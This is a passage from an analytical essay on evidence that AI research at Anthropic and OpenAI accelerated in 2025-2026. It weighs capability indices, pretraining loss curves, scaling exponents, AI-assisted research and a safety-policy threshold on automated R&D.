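nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. The 2024 break in the best ECI score mostly reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up that year, but their ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company would then have sped up once, when it began to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. Nobody credited AI assistance for the 2024 break, because the AI agents of the time were too weak to help much, so a similar break a year later may not need that explanation either.

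The published rates fit this less well. On dprkay's reading of the chart, AECI now rises 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Epoch AI found that the best models' ECI scores rose 8.3 points a year before the 2024 break and 15.5 after it. If points on the two indices are comparable, Anthropic was already progressing at the faster, reasoning-era pace before its own break and is now progressing at nearly twice that pace. o1 has almost the same score on both indices, 142.5 on AECI and 142.3 on ECI, but agreement on one model cannot establish that the scales match everywhere.

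### Training compute and AI assistance

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its staff could check this directly because Anthropic showed them how much compute it had used for each stage of training. But the public cannot reproduce the analysis.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, has since given some supporting information. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues found that growth in physical compute contributed more than algorithms did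 between 2014 and 2023, but Kaplan is describing a later period and a company that measures its own efficiency, so both can be right. However, a limit of 10^26 FLOPs is weak evidence of how fast compute grew below it, and "algorithmic progress" includes both constant-factor and scale-dependent gains.

METR is much less certain how much of the acceleration is due to AI. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) says that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgment. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR adds that much of it had several plausible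 interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace. The calculation has three steps:

1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at 2.5- to 3-fold, or 2- to 3-fold after allowing for uncertainty.
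2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, efficiency progress grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more help, perhaps a tenfold increase in labour.

Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about twelvefold. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people may misjudge their own speed-up and Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before.

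Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. The post uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45. Speeding up progress 2.5-fold through labour alone would require a 5.3-fold increase in labour. If experiment compute rises in step with labour, both need to increase only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The disagreement is partly about how to attribute the gains, because on Tadepalli's account AI assistance also makes the extra compute worth buying. On either account, the company finds improvements faster, but this does not show whether the benefits of those improvements grow with scale.

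The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, one threshold in the policy applies when the company observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

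### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

AECI combines the effects of every stage of training. The exponent criterion uses pretraining loss, which measures only the first stage. Companies rarely publish this loss for their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits on loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

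OpenAI plots log-perplexity, another name for the loss used throughout this subject. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability for the fourth. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. OpenAI measures it on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Much of this code is easy to predict, so the losses are far lower than for web pages. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce important results in mathematics.

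METR fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later one.

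Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information largely explains this change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements at once, and then had enough unused compute for a quick series of larger runs. gw offers this as the default hypothesis that other explanations must improve on. It explains both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall in loss without a recent change in the speed of invention.

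Pachocki's own wording is more compatible with a new idea. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he writes that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The word "similar" suggests that he also sees the recent progress as an avalanche of fundamental advancements. But "fundamental" has no agreed meaning here, and "avalanche" suggests many advances rather than one.

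Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Anthropic and OpenAI each test their models on their own code, so at most the slopes of their curves can be compared, not the loss values.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces several of his comparisons:

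| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points in score, about as much as the best models gained in a year after the 2024 break. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a clearly lower score. At Anthropic, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

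Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured how much open-weight models progressed in ways that pretraining loss doesn't capture. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for code, web text and other material. If it also holds for closed models, about half of recent progress would not appear in a loss curve.

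The second problem is that training choices and the format of the test can change the loss. A company that adds more code to its training text should get a lower loss on code even if its method is no better in general. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices behind pretraining gains. OpenAI's chart may also fail to correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. That could make an improvement at that point look like a standstill and exaggerate the later acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out code to test on.

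The third problem Kaplan raises is that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while two capability indices, ECI and METR's own MCI, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, so a model that reasons well over a long answer can score highly despite a mediocre loss. Longer reasoning may thus have raised the indices while pretraining did not improve, and better pretraining may then have taken over as the source of gains without making the indices rise any faster.

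### Why dates cannot reveal an exponent

Like the capability trends, a curve of loss against date combines the effects of the scaling exponent with those of growth in compute and efficiency. The irreducible loss is another unknown. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 under the usual formula, with two plausible exponents and four possible values of the irreducible loss. Nobody has published that value for OpenAI's code, but it is presumably below 0.68, because Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70.

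| Assumed floor | Growth needed if γ is 0.10 | Growth needed if γ is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 14-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 74-fold | 18-fold |
| 0.6 | 540-fold | 66-fold |

With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.10, the fall in loss could come from 74 times as much compute, a constant 74-fold gain in efficiency, or a mixture of the two. It could also come from a tenfold increase in compute along a new curve with an exponent of 0.187. All of these explanations give the same losses on the same dates.

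Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. That would help separate compute from efficiency, but the slope would still not be the scaling exponent γ, because each model has a different recipe. Suppose that γ stays at 0.10 while compute grows fourfold a year and constant-factor gains raise efficiency threefold a year. Plotted against compute, the reducible loss of successive models would fall with an apparent exponent of 0.18. If researchers then found the same kind of gains much faster, so that efficiency grew 28-fold a year, the apparent exponent would rise to 0.34, even though each recipe's own scaling curve would still have an exponent of 0.10. Measuring γ would still require a scaling ladder, in which models are trained with the same recipe at several compute budgets.

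### Which explanations fit the evidence

Benchmark effects may well explain part of Anthropic's acceleration, but probably not all of it. According to nostalgebraist, the break also appears in ordinary ECI scores, so it does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. But both indices consist largely of tasks with clear answers, which suit reinforcement learning. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 also shows how much the comparison group matters. OpenAI's loss curve avoids the problem of tuning to tests, but it concerns a different company and only one stage of training.

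A single undisclosed method with a higher exponent could help to explain a jump in progress, such as the possible one at Mythos, but not a trend that stays steep for a year. A larger model or a big constant-factor gain would also produce a jump. A higher-exponent method would bring one gain when Anthropic adopted it, and this gain would then grow as training runs became larger. But if compute increases fourfold in a year, even a change as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer raises the gain by only about 70%. A lasting 1.9-fold speed-up requires efficiency to improve about nine times as much each year as before, under the growth rates assumed above.

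A lasting change of pace is easier to explain if many improvements are being found faster, which is the mechanism that METR and Tadepalli both propose. AI assistance could just as well speed up the discovery of scale-dependent methods, like the growing models of Chen and colleagues, as that of constant-factor ones. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish these cases. METR's staff may know more, since Anthropic showed them internal metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning.
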